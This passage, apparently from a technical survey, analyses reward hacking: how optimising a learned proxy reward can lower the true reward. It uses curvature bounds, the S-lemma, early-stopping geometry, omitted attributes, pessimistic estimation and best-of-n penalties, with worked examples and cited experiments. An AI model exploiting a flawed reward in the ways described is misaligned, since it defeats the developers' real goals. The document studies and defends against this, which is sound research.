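M is copositive if it can be written as P + N, where P has no negative eigenvalues and N has no negative entries. A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently, can search for such a split. In the two-count example, −Q passes this test immediately because it has no negative entries. The test recognises every copositive matrix for up to four features but misses some for five or more. *A Complete Semidefinite Algorithm for Detecting Copositive Matrices and Tensors* (2017) gives a complete algorithm for detecting copositivity, based on semidefinite relaxations. It can produce a certificate when a matrix is copositive, but the problem remains NP-hard. The crudest option is to require that Q have no positive eigenvalues. This is quick to check and always sufficient for the curvature condition, but it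 rejects harmless proxies such as −x₁x₂.

### How much error in Q is tolerable

In practice, a proxy's curvature matrix is an estimate. Let Q = Q* + E, where Q* is the true reward's matrix and E is the error, and suppose that every eigenvalue of Q* is at most −μ, with μ > 0. The norm ‖E‖ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of E. For any unit vector v,

vᵀQv = vᵀQ*v + vᵀEv ≤ −μ + ‖E‖.

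Weyl's inequality limits how far an added matrix can shift eigenvalues. If ‖E‖ is below μ, every eigenvalue of Q therefore stays negative, so the proxy has a finite maximum for any b.

The tolerance depends on the direction in which the true reward curves least. If Q* = diag(−2, −0.1), then μ is 0.1. An error of 0.2 in the second entry produces the matrix diag(−2, 0.1) from the earlier example, and the proxy has no maximum. The same error in the first entry changes −2 to −1.8, and the proxy stays bounded above. So the inequality is a worst-case guarantee, and a proxy can stay bounded despite much larger errors in directions where the true reward curves sharply.

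Small errors in the entries of E can add up, and systematic errors can be far more dangerous than random ones of the same size. If there are 2,500 features and every entry of E is 0.001, then ‖E‖ = 2,500 × 0.001 = 2.5. If the entries are independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001, random matrix theory gives a norm of about 2 × 0.001 × √2,500 = 0.1.

Keeping the proxy bounded is also not enough to put its peak in a good place. Suppose that b is correct and only Q is wrong, and that optimisation starts from x = 0, where both rewards are 0. At the proxy's peak x̂, the slope is zero, so b = −Qx̂. Substituting this into the true reward gives

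r*(x̂) = −½x̂ᵀ(Q* + 2E)x̂.

The error now counts twice, so if ‖E‖ is below μ/2, the true reward is higher at the proxy's peak than at the start (unless b = 0, in which case the peak is the start). If ‖E‖ is between μ/2 and μ, the proxy still has a finite maximum, but the true reward there may be lower than at the start.

The following table works this out for a single feature with a true reward of x − 0.05x², so μ = 0.1.

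| Error in the curvature | Location of the proxy's peak | Proxy reward there | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 4.69 |
| 0.04 | 16.7 | 8.33 | 2.78 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 25 | 12.5 | −6.25 |
| 0.08 | 50 | 25 | −75 |
| 0.1 | none | no maximum | no floor |

With an error of 0.08, the proxy is still bounded and has a maximum of 25, but the true reward at that point is −75. A developer who relied on the eigenvalues alone would think the proxy was well behaved.

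### A floor under the true reward

To put a floor under the true reward, we have to compare the two curvature matrices directly. Suppose first that both rewards peak at the same point. We can place that point at the origin and set both peak heights to 0:

r̂(x) = −½xᵀBx and r*(x) = −½xᵀAx,

where every eigenvalue of B is positive and no eigenvalue of A is negative. An optimiser that reached the exact peak would do no harm. Real optimisers usually stop short of it, so the relevant question is how low the true reward can be among points whose proxy reward is at least −c.

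We can derive the answer by changing coordinates to y = B^(1/2)x. The condition on the proxy becomes ‖y‖² ≤ 2c, so the allowed points form a ball. The true reward becomes −½yᵀMy, where M = B^(−1/2)AB^(−1/2). Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of M. On the ball, yᵀMy is at most 2cΛ, and it reaches that value along the corresponding eigenvector. Therefore

worst true reward = −cΛ.

The eigenvalues of M are the generalised eigenvalues of A and B. Λ is the largest value of vᵀAv/vᵀBv over all directions v, so it measures how badly the proxy can understate the true reward's curvature.

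Let A be the identity matrix, B = diag(1, 0.1) and c = 0.5. Then M = diag(1, 10) and Λ = 10, so the worst true reward is −5, which occurs at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = √10 ≈ 3.16. At that point the proxy is 0.5 below its maximum, while the true reward is 5 below its own.

The eigenvalues of A and B alone don't determine this ratio. For example, A = diag(1, 0.1) and B = diag(0.1, 1) have the same eigenvalues, but Λ is 10 because the proxy is nearly flat in the direction where the true reward falls fastest.

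The bound also covers policies that produce a range of outputs. The definition of Λ ensures that r*(x) ≥ Λr̂(x) at every point x, so the same inequality holds for average rewards. If Λ = 10, a policy with an average proxy reward of −0.5 has an average true reward of at least −5.

An error tolerance for Q gives a limit on Λ too. If every eigenvalue of A is at least μ and the error A − B has norm ε, with ε below μ, then

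Λ ≤ μ/(μ − ε).

An error of half the tolerance at most doubles the loss, and an error of 90% of the tolerance can multiply it by ten, as in the example with B = diag(1, 0.1). Without some assumption about A, however, the true reward has no lower bound, because the proxy's curvature does not limit how sharply the true reward can fall.

### Different peaks and the S-lemma

If the two rewards peak at different points, a single change of coordinates no longer gives the answer. The S-lemma, a classical result about pairs of quadratic functions, handles this case. Suppose we want to prove that r*(x) ≥ −m whenever r̂(x) ≥ −c. It is enough to find a number w ≥ 0 such that

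r*(x) + m ≥ w(r̂(x) + c) for every x.

Wherever the proxy is at least −c, the right-hand side is non-negative, so the true reward is at least −m. The S-lemma gives the converse when some point has a proxy reward strictly above −c. In that case, if the floor −m is valid, a suitable w exists, so searching over w can certify any valid floor.

Suppose we move the true reward's peak in the previous example to (0, −1) and change nothing else. The inequality then requires w > 10, and each such w gives a valid floor. The floor is −11 for w = 20, −9 for w = 12, and −8.66 for the best choice, w ≈ 13.2. This best floor is the exact worst case, which again occurs at x₂ = √10, now 4.16 units from the true peak. Moving the peak by one unit therefore increases the largest possible loss from 5 to 8.66.

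For a given w and m, the inequality holds if a matrix with one more row and column than Q has no negative eigenvalue. A semidefinite program can search for the best w and m together, which makes the problem much easier than optimising a quadratic over a polyhedron, even though the true reward and the proxy may curve in different directions.

The converse can fail when there are several quadratic constraints, for example if a developer requires an output to score above a threshold on each of three proxies. Non-negative multipliers for the three constraints still give a valid floor, but even the best such floor may be lower than the worst case. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (2026) studies when the S-lemma extends to such systems.

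## Why does the true reward rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising?

The eigenvalue conditions describe where a quadratic proxy peaks and how low the true reward can be near that peak. But the true reward may be much higher on the way to the peak than at the peak itself. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. With very small steps, the path becomes a smooth curve x(t), where t measures the amount of optimisation.

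### Gradient ascent on a quadratic proxy

Along each principal axis, gradient ascent on a quadratic proxy proceeds independently of the others. Let −cᵢ be the eigenvalue on the i-th axis, with cᵢ > 0, and let ẑᵢ be the coordinate of the proxy's peak. The slope on that axis is cᵢ(ẑᵢ − zᵢ), which gives

zᵢ(t) = ẑᵢ + (zᵢ(0) − ẑᵢ)e^(−cᵢt).

The remaining distance halves every 0.69/cᵢ units of time, so x approaches the peak faster in directions where the proxy curves more sharply. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) gives the same kind of solution for fitting a linear model by least squares, where the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the inputs determine the speeds.

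Suppose the two rewards are

r* = −½[(x₁ − 1)² + x₂²] and r̂ = −½[(x₁ − 1)² + 0.1(x₂ − 3)²].

The proxy matches the true reward in x₁, but its optimum for x₂ is 3 instead of 0. Its curvature in x₂ has a magnitude of only 0.1, so optimisation moves x₂ towards 3 slowly. Starting from the origin, x₁ = 1 − e^(−t) and x₂ = 3(1 − e^(−0.1t)).

| t | x₁ | x₂ | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
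| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 | −0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.34 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.20 | −0.49 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.90 | −0.06 | −1.80 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 2.85 | −0.001 | −4.06 |
| limit | 1 | 3 | 0 | −4.5 |

At first almost all the movement is in x₁, where the two rewards agree. By t = 1.2 most of the improvement from x₁ is over, and the slow drift in x₂ starts to lower the true reward faster than x₁ raises it. Just after t = 4 the true reward drops below its starting value. The proxy rises smoothly throughout, so nobody could find the best stopping time from the proxy alone.

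The rate at which the true reward changes along the path is the dot product of the two gradients, ∇r*·∇r̂. It is positive while the gradients are less than 90° apart. In the example they start 17° apart and are at right angles at t = 1.2, when the true reward peaks.

### The same error in the steep direction

Swapping the proxy's curvatures gives r̂ = −½[0.1(x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 3)²]. The proxy still peaks at (1, 3), and the true reward there is still −4.5, but x₂ now moves ten times as fast as before and x₁ ten times as slowly. The true reward peaks near t = 0.01, at −0.4994, and falls to −2.21 by t = 1. Stopping at that peak gains 0.0006 over the starting point, compared with 0.40 before the swap. The gain is so small because the gradients of the proxy and the true reward start 88° apart, so following the proxy barely raises the true reward even at the start.

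Early stopping therefore helps when the proxy's errors lie in its flat directions. There is some reason to expect this in regression. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) analyses kernel gradient flow, which is gradient descent for a family of regression methods. In the regime where early stopping helps, the directions with the smallest eigenvalues have the most noise relative to signal, and training fits them last. The same matrix controls both the noise and the speed of fitting. But a proxy's curvature over outputs is part of what the reward model has learned, and in general nothing makes its errors lie in the flat directions.

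*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy by following the slope of its average reward. If a reward model gives similar scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, both the proxy reward and the true reward rise extremely slowly, however accurate the model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can even raise the true reward more slowly than a less accurate one. The swapped example is a case of this, because the proxy gives only a weak signal about x₁, where it is right, and a strong signal about x₂, where it is wrong.

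A single rise and fall is only one possible curve for the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

With quadratic rewards, the true reward can rise again after it falls. Let the true reward be −½[(x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂²] and the proxy −½[0.1(x₁ − 1.5)² + (x₂ − 1)²]. Under gradient ascent on the proxy from the origin, the true reward rises from −1.125 to −1.09, falls to about −1.14, and then climbs to −0.5 as x₁ slowly approaches 1.5. Stopping at the first decline would miss nearly all the available gain.

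*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection by proxy score gets stronger, assuming only that the true reward is bounded. But boundedness is not enough. Suppose proxy scores are normal under the reference policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the average true reward at score s is sin s. The tilted policy's average true reward is then 0.61 sin(1/τ), which keeps rising and falling as τ approaches 0. For both tilted policies and best-of-n, there is at most one peak if the average true reward at each score rises up to some score and falls after it.

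### Linear rewards on a polytope

The true reward can also turn down when both rewards are linear, if the optimiser runs into a limit, as in the earlier example of padded answers. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains how this happens in a Markov decision process. A policy chooses an action a in each state s, and its visit frequency for the pair (s, a) is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy's return, meaning its expected discounted total reward, is the sum over all pairs of visit frequency times reward:

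J(π) = η·R,

where η is the vector of visit frequencies and R the vector of rewards. Returns are therefore linear in η, even though they can depend on the policy's probabilities in a complicated way.

The possible vectors η form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. With two states and two actions, there are four such policies. η has four entries, but the region is only two-dimensional because the entries must be consistent with how the environment moves between states.

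The paper projects two reward vectors onto the space that the polytope spans, then measures the angle θ between the projections. The projection removes differences that affect every policy equally. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Steepest ascent on the proxy starts inside the polytope and moves in a straight line along the projected proxy vector. The true return also rises as long as the angle θ between this vector and the true reward vector is below 90°. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the direction along that face in which the proxy rises fastest. The true return may fall in that direction.

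A comment under *Constructing Goodhart*, a blog post about building simple models of Goodhart's law, suggests an example in which an optimiser maximises the proxy x over the disc x² + y² ≤ 2, while the true reward is x + y. The path starts at (0.5, 1), where the true reward is 1.5, and runs straight to the edge at (1, 1), where the true reward is 2. It then follows the edge to (1.41, 0), where the true reward is 1.41, lower than at the start. Inside the disc, the optimiser can raise x without changing y, but on this part of the edge, raising x lowers y. In a polytope, which has flat faces, the path would bend at corners instead of following a curve.

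The post uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory to show that the starting point matters. The factory was paid by the number of nails, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If it had started with absurdly large nails, smaller moulds would have improved both number and usefulness. Harm becomes likely once people have made all the improvements that require no sacrifice, because every further increase in the number of nails then means giving up something else.

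Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face, and let θ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The path along the face makes an angle of 90° − φ with the proxy, so its angle with the true reward can be as large as 90° − φ + θ. The true reward falls along the face if this angle exceeds 90°, which can happen only if θ > φ. For example, if θ = 30°, the true reward cannot fall along a face with φ = 40°, but it can along one with φ = 20°.

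The paper also proves that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. That gain is proportional to sin φ, so φ shrinks along the path, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall each time the path turns.

### A stopping rule and what it costs

This geometry gives a stopping rule that needs no access to the true reward, only an upper limit θ on the angle. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

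(gain in proxy return)/(distance moved in η) < sin θ · ‖R̂‖,

where ‖R̂‖ is the length of the projected proxy vector and also the gain per unit of distance inside the polytope. With θ = 30°, training stops once the proxy rises at less than half that rate. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

No step that the rule allows lowers the true return, whichever reward within θ of the proxy is the true one. Once the inequality holds, a further step would lower the return for at least one of those rewards. Because the gain per unit of distance never increases, the stopping point also has the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path, if we compare candidate rewards of equal length.

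One variant ignores the path and searches all policies for the one with the best worst case. It maximises the component of η along the proxy minus tan θ times the component perpendicular to the proxy. At 45° the two components have equal weight. Every local maximum of this objective is also global, so the search can't get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

The paper also gives a bound on how far the stopped policy falls short of the best one. For rewards of length 1, the bound is the polytope's diameter minus cos θ times the distance travelled. However, the proof assumes the gain in true return is cos θ times that distance, which is exact before the first turn but can overstate the gain afterwards.

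To see how common such falls are, the researchers ran experiments in small grid worlds, grids with a cliff, tree-shaped environments and random ones with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed in growing amounts of the other to produce ten proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 training curves. In follow-up tests, larger angles were associated with larger falls, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in size, which would make sense if the position of the faces also matters. Falls were also larger for agents that gave more weight to the distant future, while the number of states made no significant difference.

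The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost true reward on average in every type of environment, from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff worlds. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, while a quarter of the cliff runs lost more than 71%. Losses were smaller when the angle was small.

The researchers could compute the angle because they had both rewards. With a learned proxy, somebody has to estimate it, and if the estimate is too low, the policy may in the worst case do as much damage as one trained without a stopping rule. A limit on the angle is a strong assumption because it concerns the whole reward vector, including situations nobody has seen. In cases of extremal Goodhart, an estimate based on familiar behaviour will be too low. A very cautious θ doesn't help much either, because at θ = 80° the path must stay within 10° of the proxy's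 direction, so training would often stop at the first face.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* models a common error, in which the proxy omits some of the things people care about. In the model, the world has L attributes, and true utility increases with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and limited resources make it impossible to raise all of them forever. The proxy increases with J of the attributes, where J < L, and ignores the others.

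If optimisation settles at a point, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, so the proxy would not yet have reached its maximum.

The paper's example is a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and cannot go below zero. As the optimiser shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

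The loss is modest in this example because the minimum is zero. The main theorem deals with much lower minimums. For any proxy that omits an attribute and any utility level u, however low, complete optimisation ends with a utility of u or less if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This result holds exactly when, for every u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a closed and bounded set. Informally, this condition means that a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad.

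An example with two attributes shows what this condition does. Let s₁ + s₂ be at most 10, and let the proxy reward only s₁. If utility is also s₁ + s₂, then moving from (5, 5) to (15, −5) leaves utility at 10, because each unit lost in s₂ is gained in s₁. The set of states with utility of at least 9 extends without limit, so the condition fails. Now suppose each attribute instead contributes 1 − e^(−s) to utility, so that further increases add less and less. Utility is then 1.99 at (5, 5), about 1 at (10, 0) and −146 at (15, −5). Diminishing returns like these satisfy the theorem's condition.

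The theorem describes the end point of complete optimisation, whichever algorithm is used, and doesn't guarantee that utility rises first. The paper also gives ways to avoid a bad outcome when utility has diminishing returns and the resource limit is convex. If the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute fixed, a proxy that matches the true utility in the remaining attributes is safe. Alternatively, people can reward whichever attributes matter most at the moment and revise the proxy as the world changes. Each revision then brings an improvement, provided that the optimiser moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. Without the assumption about waste, switching the system off immediately gives the best worst-case result.

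Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a choice about effort instead of an optimisation path. An agent divides a fixed budget among N dimensions of quality, of which an evaluator measures only K. The agent weights each measured dimension by a mixture of the evaluator's weight and the true weight, and each unmeasured dimension by only a fraction of its true weight. With diminishing returns to effort, the agent never puts more effort into unmeasured dimensions than the best allocation would, and total quality is always below the best possible.

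Suppose quality has two dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and effort e on a dimension produces quality √e. The evaluator measures only the first dimension and gives it a weight of 0.8. If the agent's objective is an equal mixture of the true weights and the evaluator's, its weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and it divides 100 units of effort 76 to 24. Total quality is then 13.6, compared with 14.1 for an even split.

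The example also contradicts Wang and Huang's corollary that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever the evaluator's weight is below the true weight. Here the evaluator's weight is too low, yet the measured dimension gets 76 units instead of 50, because the unmeasured one has lost even more weight. Their distortion index, the agent's weight divided by the true weight, therefore has to be compared across dimensions. Its value for a single dimension is not enough to determine whether that dimension gets too much effort.

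They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension of quality, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. This calculation doesn't account for how much each dimension matters.

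These results show a shortfall from the best allocation, but they don't imply that the true reward falls. In the model, a larger budget still produces more total quality. Wang and Huang conjecture, with a partial argument, that quality might decline once an agent is capable enough to make its outputs harder to evaluate.

### When full optimisation is the best choice

Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that pushing an uncertain proxy to its limit can be optimal. In his example, a robot moves along a row of three squares. Either the left or the right square gives a reward of 1 per turn, and the robot can never find out which. It assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left square and 49.9% to the right. Staying on the left forever earns an expected 0.501 per turn, while walking back and forth between the ends earns 0.25, because the robot spends half its time in the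 middle.

Suppose someone who cares only about the right square had to choose the robot's policy before knowing which square it would consider more likely. They would tell it to pick one side and stay there, because a fair compromise would waste turns. They would choose this policy even though ignoring a possibility with a 49.9% chance looks like a textbook case of Goodhart's law.

The same reasoning explains why early stopping gave up so much true reward in the polytope experiments. Suppose the possible true rewards are spread evenly around the proxy, all at angle θ. Their components perpendicular to the proxy cancel, so their average is cos θ times the proxy. Because expected return is linear in the reward, the average true return is highest when the policy fully optimises the proxy. The stopping rule protects against the worst of the possible true rewards, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement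 Learning* acknowledges that the return under most of the others would have kept rising. Whether it is better to stop early depends on how much worse a disaster is than an ordinary loss.

Diminishing returns change the robot's decision. Armstrong reduces the reward for each turn on a square to 1/(log n + 1), where n is the number of turns already spent there. After 1,000 turns on the left, another turn there earns only 0.13 if left is correct, while a first turn on the right would earn 1 if right is correct. The best policy now keeps returning to both squares, however unlikely one of them is to be correct. He thinks that much of people's fear of Goodhart's law comes from knowing that their values also have diminishing returns, so that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both.

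The available compromises also matter. If another square scores 0.7 under one reward and 0.5 under the other, its expected score is 0.60, so the robot moves there and gains something under both rewards. If the square scores 1.5 under the more likely reward and −0.1 under the other, its expected score is 0.70, and the robot chooses it even though this may do harm.

Armstrong's defence of full optimisation has four conditions. The system must maximise the probability-weighted average of the candidate rewards, not only the most likely one. It must put all candidates on a comparable scale, or the ones that are easy to push to extreme values will dominate. It must represent diminishing returns explicitly. And the ideal reward must be among the candidates, without a penalty for being complicated, which he considers the hardest condition to guarantee. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah adds that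 the argument assumes the system can't learn any more about the true reward. If it can, committing to the current best guess is almost always worse.

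## How does preference data limit the reward error in each direction?

The stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and the curvature test requires a limit on the error in Q. These limits are useful only if we can establish them without knowing the true reward. For linear rewards, preference data limits the reward error tightly in some directions and loosely in others.

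The standard result comes from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). They assume that the true reward is linear in a known, fixed feature vector, people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the feature and weight vectors have bounded norm. The estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that makes the recorded choices most probable.

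A comparison carries information only about the difference z between the two answers' feature vectors. We can therefore describe the coverage of n comparisons by the matrix

Σ_D = z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ.

The subscript D, for data, distinguishes it from the covariance Σ of the reference policy's outputs. (Zhu and colleagues divide the sum by n, which only moves a factor of n into the radius below.) With probability at least 1 − δ,

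(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ_D(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ R², where R = C√(p + log(1/δ))/γ.

Here p is the number of features, C is an unspecified constant, and γ depends on the range of the rewards. The inequality confines the true weights to an ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid is wider in directions where the compared answers differ less.

To get the error along a direction v, we insert Σ_D^(1/2) and its inverse into the dot product:

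(θ̂ − θ*)·v = [Σ_D^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ*)]·[Σ_D^(−1/2)v] ≤ R√(vᵀΣ_D⁻¹v).

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The first bracket has length at most R, and the second has length √(vᵀΣ_D⁻¹v).

Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons the answers differ by one unit in the first feature only, and in 10 comparisons they differ by one unit in the second feature only. The eigenvalues of Σ_D are then 1,000 and 10. If R = 1, the error is at most 1/√1,000 = 0.032 along the first axis and 1/√10 = 0.316 along the second. A move of 10 units could therefore produce an exploitation gap of 0.32 along the first axis and 3.2 along the second.

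The bound holds for all directions at once, so it covers the direction an optimiser reaches by training against θ̂. In the Gaussian model, if people compare pairs drawn from the reference policy, Σ_D is about 2nΣ and the gap is at most R√(K/n).

The theorem is a better guide to the shape of the error than to its size. If two answers can differ in reward by at most m, the proof gives 1/γ = 2 + e^m + e^(−m), which is 9.5 for m = 2 but about 22,000 for m = 10. When one answer is far better, nearly everyone chooses it, so we learn little from their choices about how much better it is.

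### A direction without data

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a prompt has two possible answers with feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparisons determine the second weight but contain no information about the first, however many people make them. Each answer's score includes the first weight, so it is completely uncertain. But the first weight cancels in the difference between the scores, and that difference is enough to choose between the answers.

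Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline vector from all feature vectors before measuring uncertainty. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the first answer becomes (0, 1), and after n comparisons the uncertainty of its score is only R/√n. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

The unknown weight matters once the optimiser can reach answers with a different first feature. The reward for an answer with features (2, 0) differs from the reward for (1, 0) by the first weight. The existing comparisons fit equally well whether that weight is +1 or −1.

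### Why maximising the plain estimate can fail

A second example has four answers and true weights of −1 and 0.1 (leaving out a third feature that is zero for every answer). People compare A with B many times and B with C only once. B is worse than C by one point, but under the Bradley–Terry model B has a 27% chance of winning that comparison.

If B wins, the estimated first weight is positive. Maximum likelihood would make it infinite, but Zhu and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at 2, which limits it to about 1.36. The table shows this case after 10,000 comparisons of A with B, assuming they estimate the second weight exactly. It uses C as the baseline and R = 4.

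| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A policy that maximises the estimated reward picks A, which is one point worse than D. Further comparisons of A with B don't correct the mistake, so the expected loss stays near 0.27 as the data grow. The theorem's lower bound is 0.1. The estimate is accurate where the data are plentiful, but the optimiser selects an answer whose reward happens to be overestimated.

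Pessimistic maximum likelihood replaces each score with the lowest score that any weight vector in the ellipsoid would give:

pessimistic score = θ̂·x − R√(xᵀΣ_D⁻¹x),

where x is the feature vector minus the baseline. If Σ_D has a zero eigenvalue, the method first adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible, which enlarges the radius slightly.

The pessimistic policy picks D, the best answer, even though nobody compared D with any other answer. D differs from C only in the second feature, and the comparisons of A with B measure that feature's weight precisely. With fewer than 1,600 of these comparisons, the penalty on D would exceed 0.1, and the policy would pick C, a worse answer.

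### What pessimism guarantees

The guarantee follows in a few steps. Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and let Ĵ(π) be the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the ellipsoid gives it, both measured from the baseline. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises Ĵ. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, then J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂). Since π̂ maximises Ĵ, we also have Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) for every other policy π. And Ĵ(π) can fall short of J(π) by at most twice the uncertainty of π. Therefore

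J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2R√(x̄ᵀΣ_D⁻¹x̄),

where x̄ is the average feature vector of π minus the baseline.

The only uncertainty in this bound is that of the comparison policy π, so the data need to cover a good comparison policy but not every bad answer an optimiser might find. The bound for the plain estimate also includes the uncertainty of the policy selected using that estimate, and optimisation can make this uncertainty very large.

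If π is the reference policy and the baseline is its average features, x̄ is zero. The pessimistic policy then does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward, whatever the data cover. Clipping a score cannot provide this kind of lower bound on the true reward, but the bound assumes linear rewards and a correct radius.

To guarantee a near-optimal policy, however, the data must cover the best policy's average features, x̄. Zhu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement. In the worst case, any method falls short of the best policy by an amount proportional to C√(p/n), where C = √n · √(x̄ᵀΣ_D⁻¹x̄) is the coverage coefficient.

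Differences between annotators also affect coverage. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number that represents the annotator's reliability. When two answers have similar rewards, halving this number roughly quadruples the comparisons needed for the same precision. The method produces confidence intervals for rewards and a pessimistic form of best-of-n whose expected shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. But Liu and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the relevant covariance matrix is positive, which rules out directions without data, such as the first feature in the two-answer example.

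### Caution in best-of-n sampling

Yu and colleagues apply pessimism to best-of-n without using the preference data. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the features that a fixed network computes from typical answers. The predictor does badly on unfamiliar answers, so its error can be used to measure uncertainty. They subtract this error from the reward and call the method caution. Reinforcement learning researchers have long added such an error to the reward to encourage exploration, a method known as curiosity.

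Their theorem uses the linear-Gaussian setting described earlier. The true weights lie in a subspace V of the feature space, and all the proxy's spurious weight lies outside it. If the predictor trains only on answers inside V, training never changes its response to feature components outside V. The predictor's error on an answer therefore stays roughly proportional to the length of the answer's component outside V.

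By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the spurious part of the score is at most the length of the spurious weight vector times the length of the spurious feature component. A penalty at least this large keeps the corrected score at or below the true reward. The expected shortfall from the best of the n candidates then stays below a constant that doesn't depend on n, whereas the shortfall of ordinary best-of-n grows like √(log n). For large n, the advantage of using the penalty therefore grows at least in proportion to √(log n).

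In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates and ρ = 0.5, ordinary best-of-n gained 1.62 out of a possible 3.24. If there is only one spurious feature, the smallest penalty the theorem allows exactly cancels the spurious part of the score when that part is positive, and lowers the score further when it is negative. About half of the candidates are therefore ranked by true reward alone, and the expected gain is at least 3.04.

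The penalty works less well when there are many spurious directions. Suppose there are 100 independent directions outside V, each with the same variance, and the proxy puts weight on only one of them. Most of the chance variation in the length of a candidate's outside component comes from the 99 harmless directions, so the penalty adds noise to the selection. With 1,000 candidates and the same penalty strength, the gain is about 1.4, which is worse than without the penalty. The theorem still holds, but the penalty helps only at much larger n.

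Yu and colleagues added caution to the best-of-n experiments described earlier, with up to 512 answers per question. The predictor learned to reproduce a hidden layer of the reward model only on answers to school maths questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in per cent.

| Selection by | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Hard reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard) |
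|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on school maths. But on the two harder sets, the penalty did better without the reward model than with it, so much of the benefit seems to come from preferring typical answers. One likely reason is that this preference lowers the rank of badly formatted answers. For example, a long, wrong answer that lacked the required format ranked first of 1,000 candidates by proxy reward and 996th after the correction. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems the penalty alone at least filters out badly formatted answers.

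At n = 512 and the same penalty weight, accuracy was 74.9% when the predictor had to reproduce a random network, compared with 81.0% when it had to reproduce the reward model's hidden layer. Predictors that fitted their training data more closely gave slightly worse results, probably because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers and so failed to flag them.

The linear theorem doesn't fully explain these results, because the experiments trained the predictor on the language model's own answers. In the theorem's setting, those answers have components outside V, so a linear predictor would learn those components too and the penalty would disappear.

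### Can preference data cover a language model's best policy?

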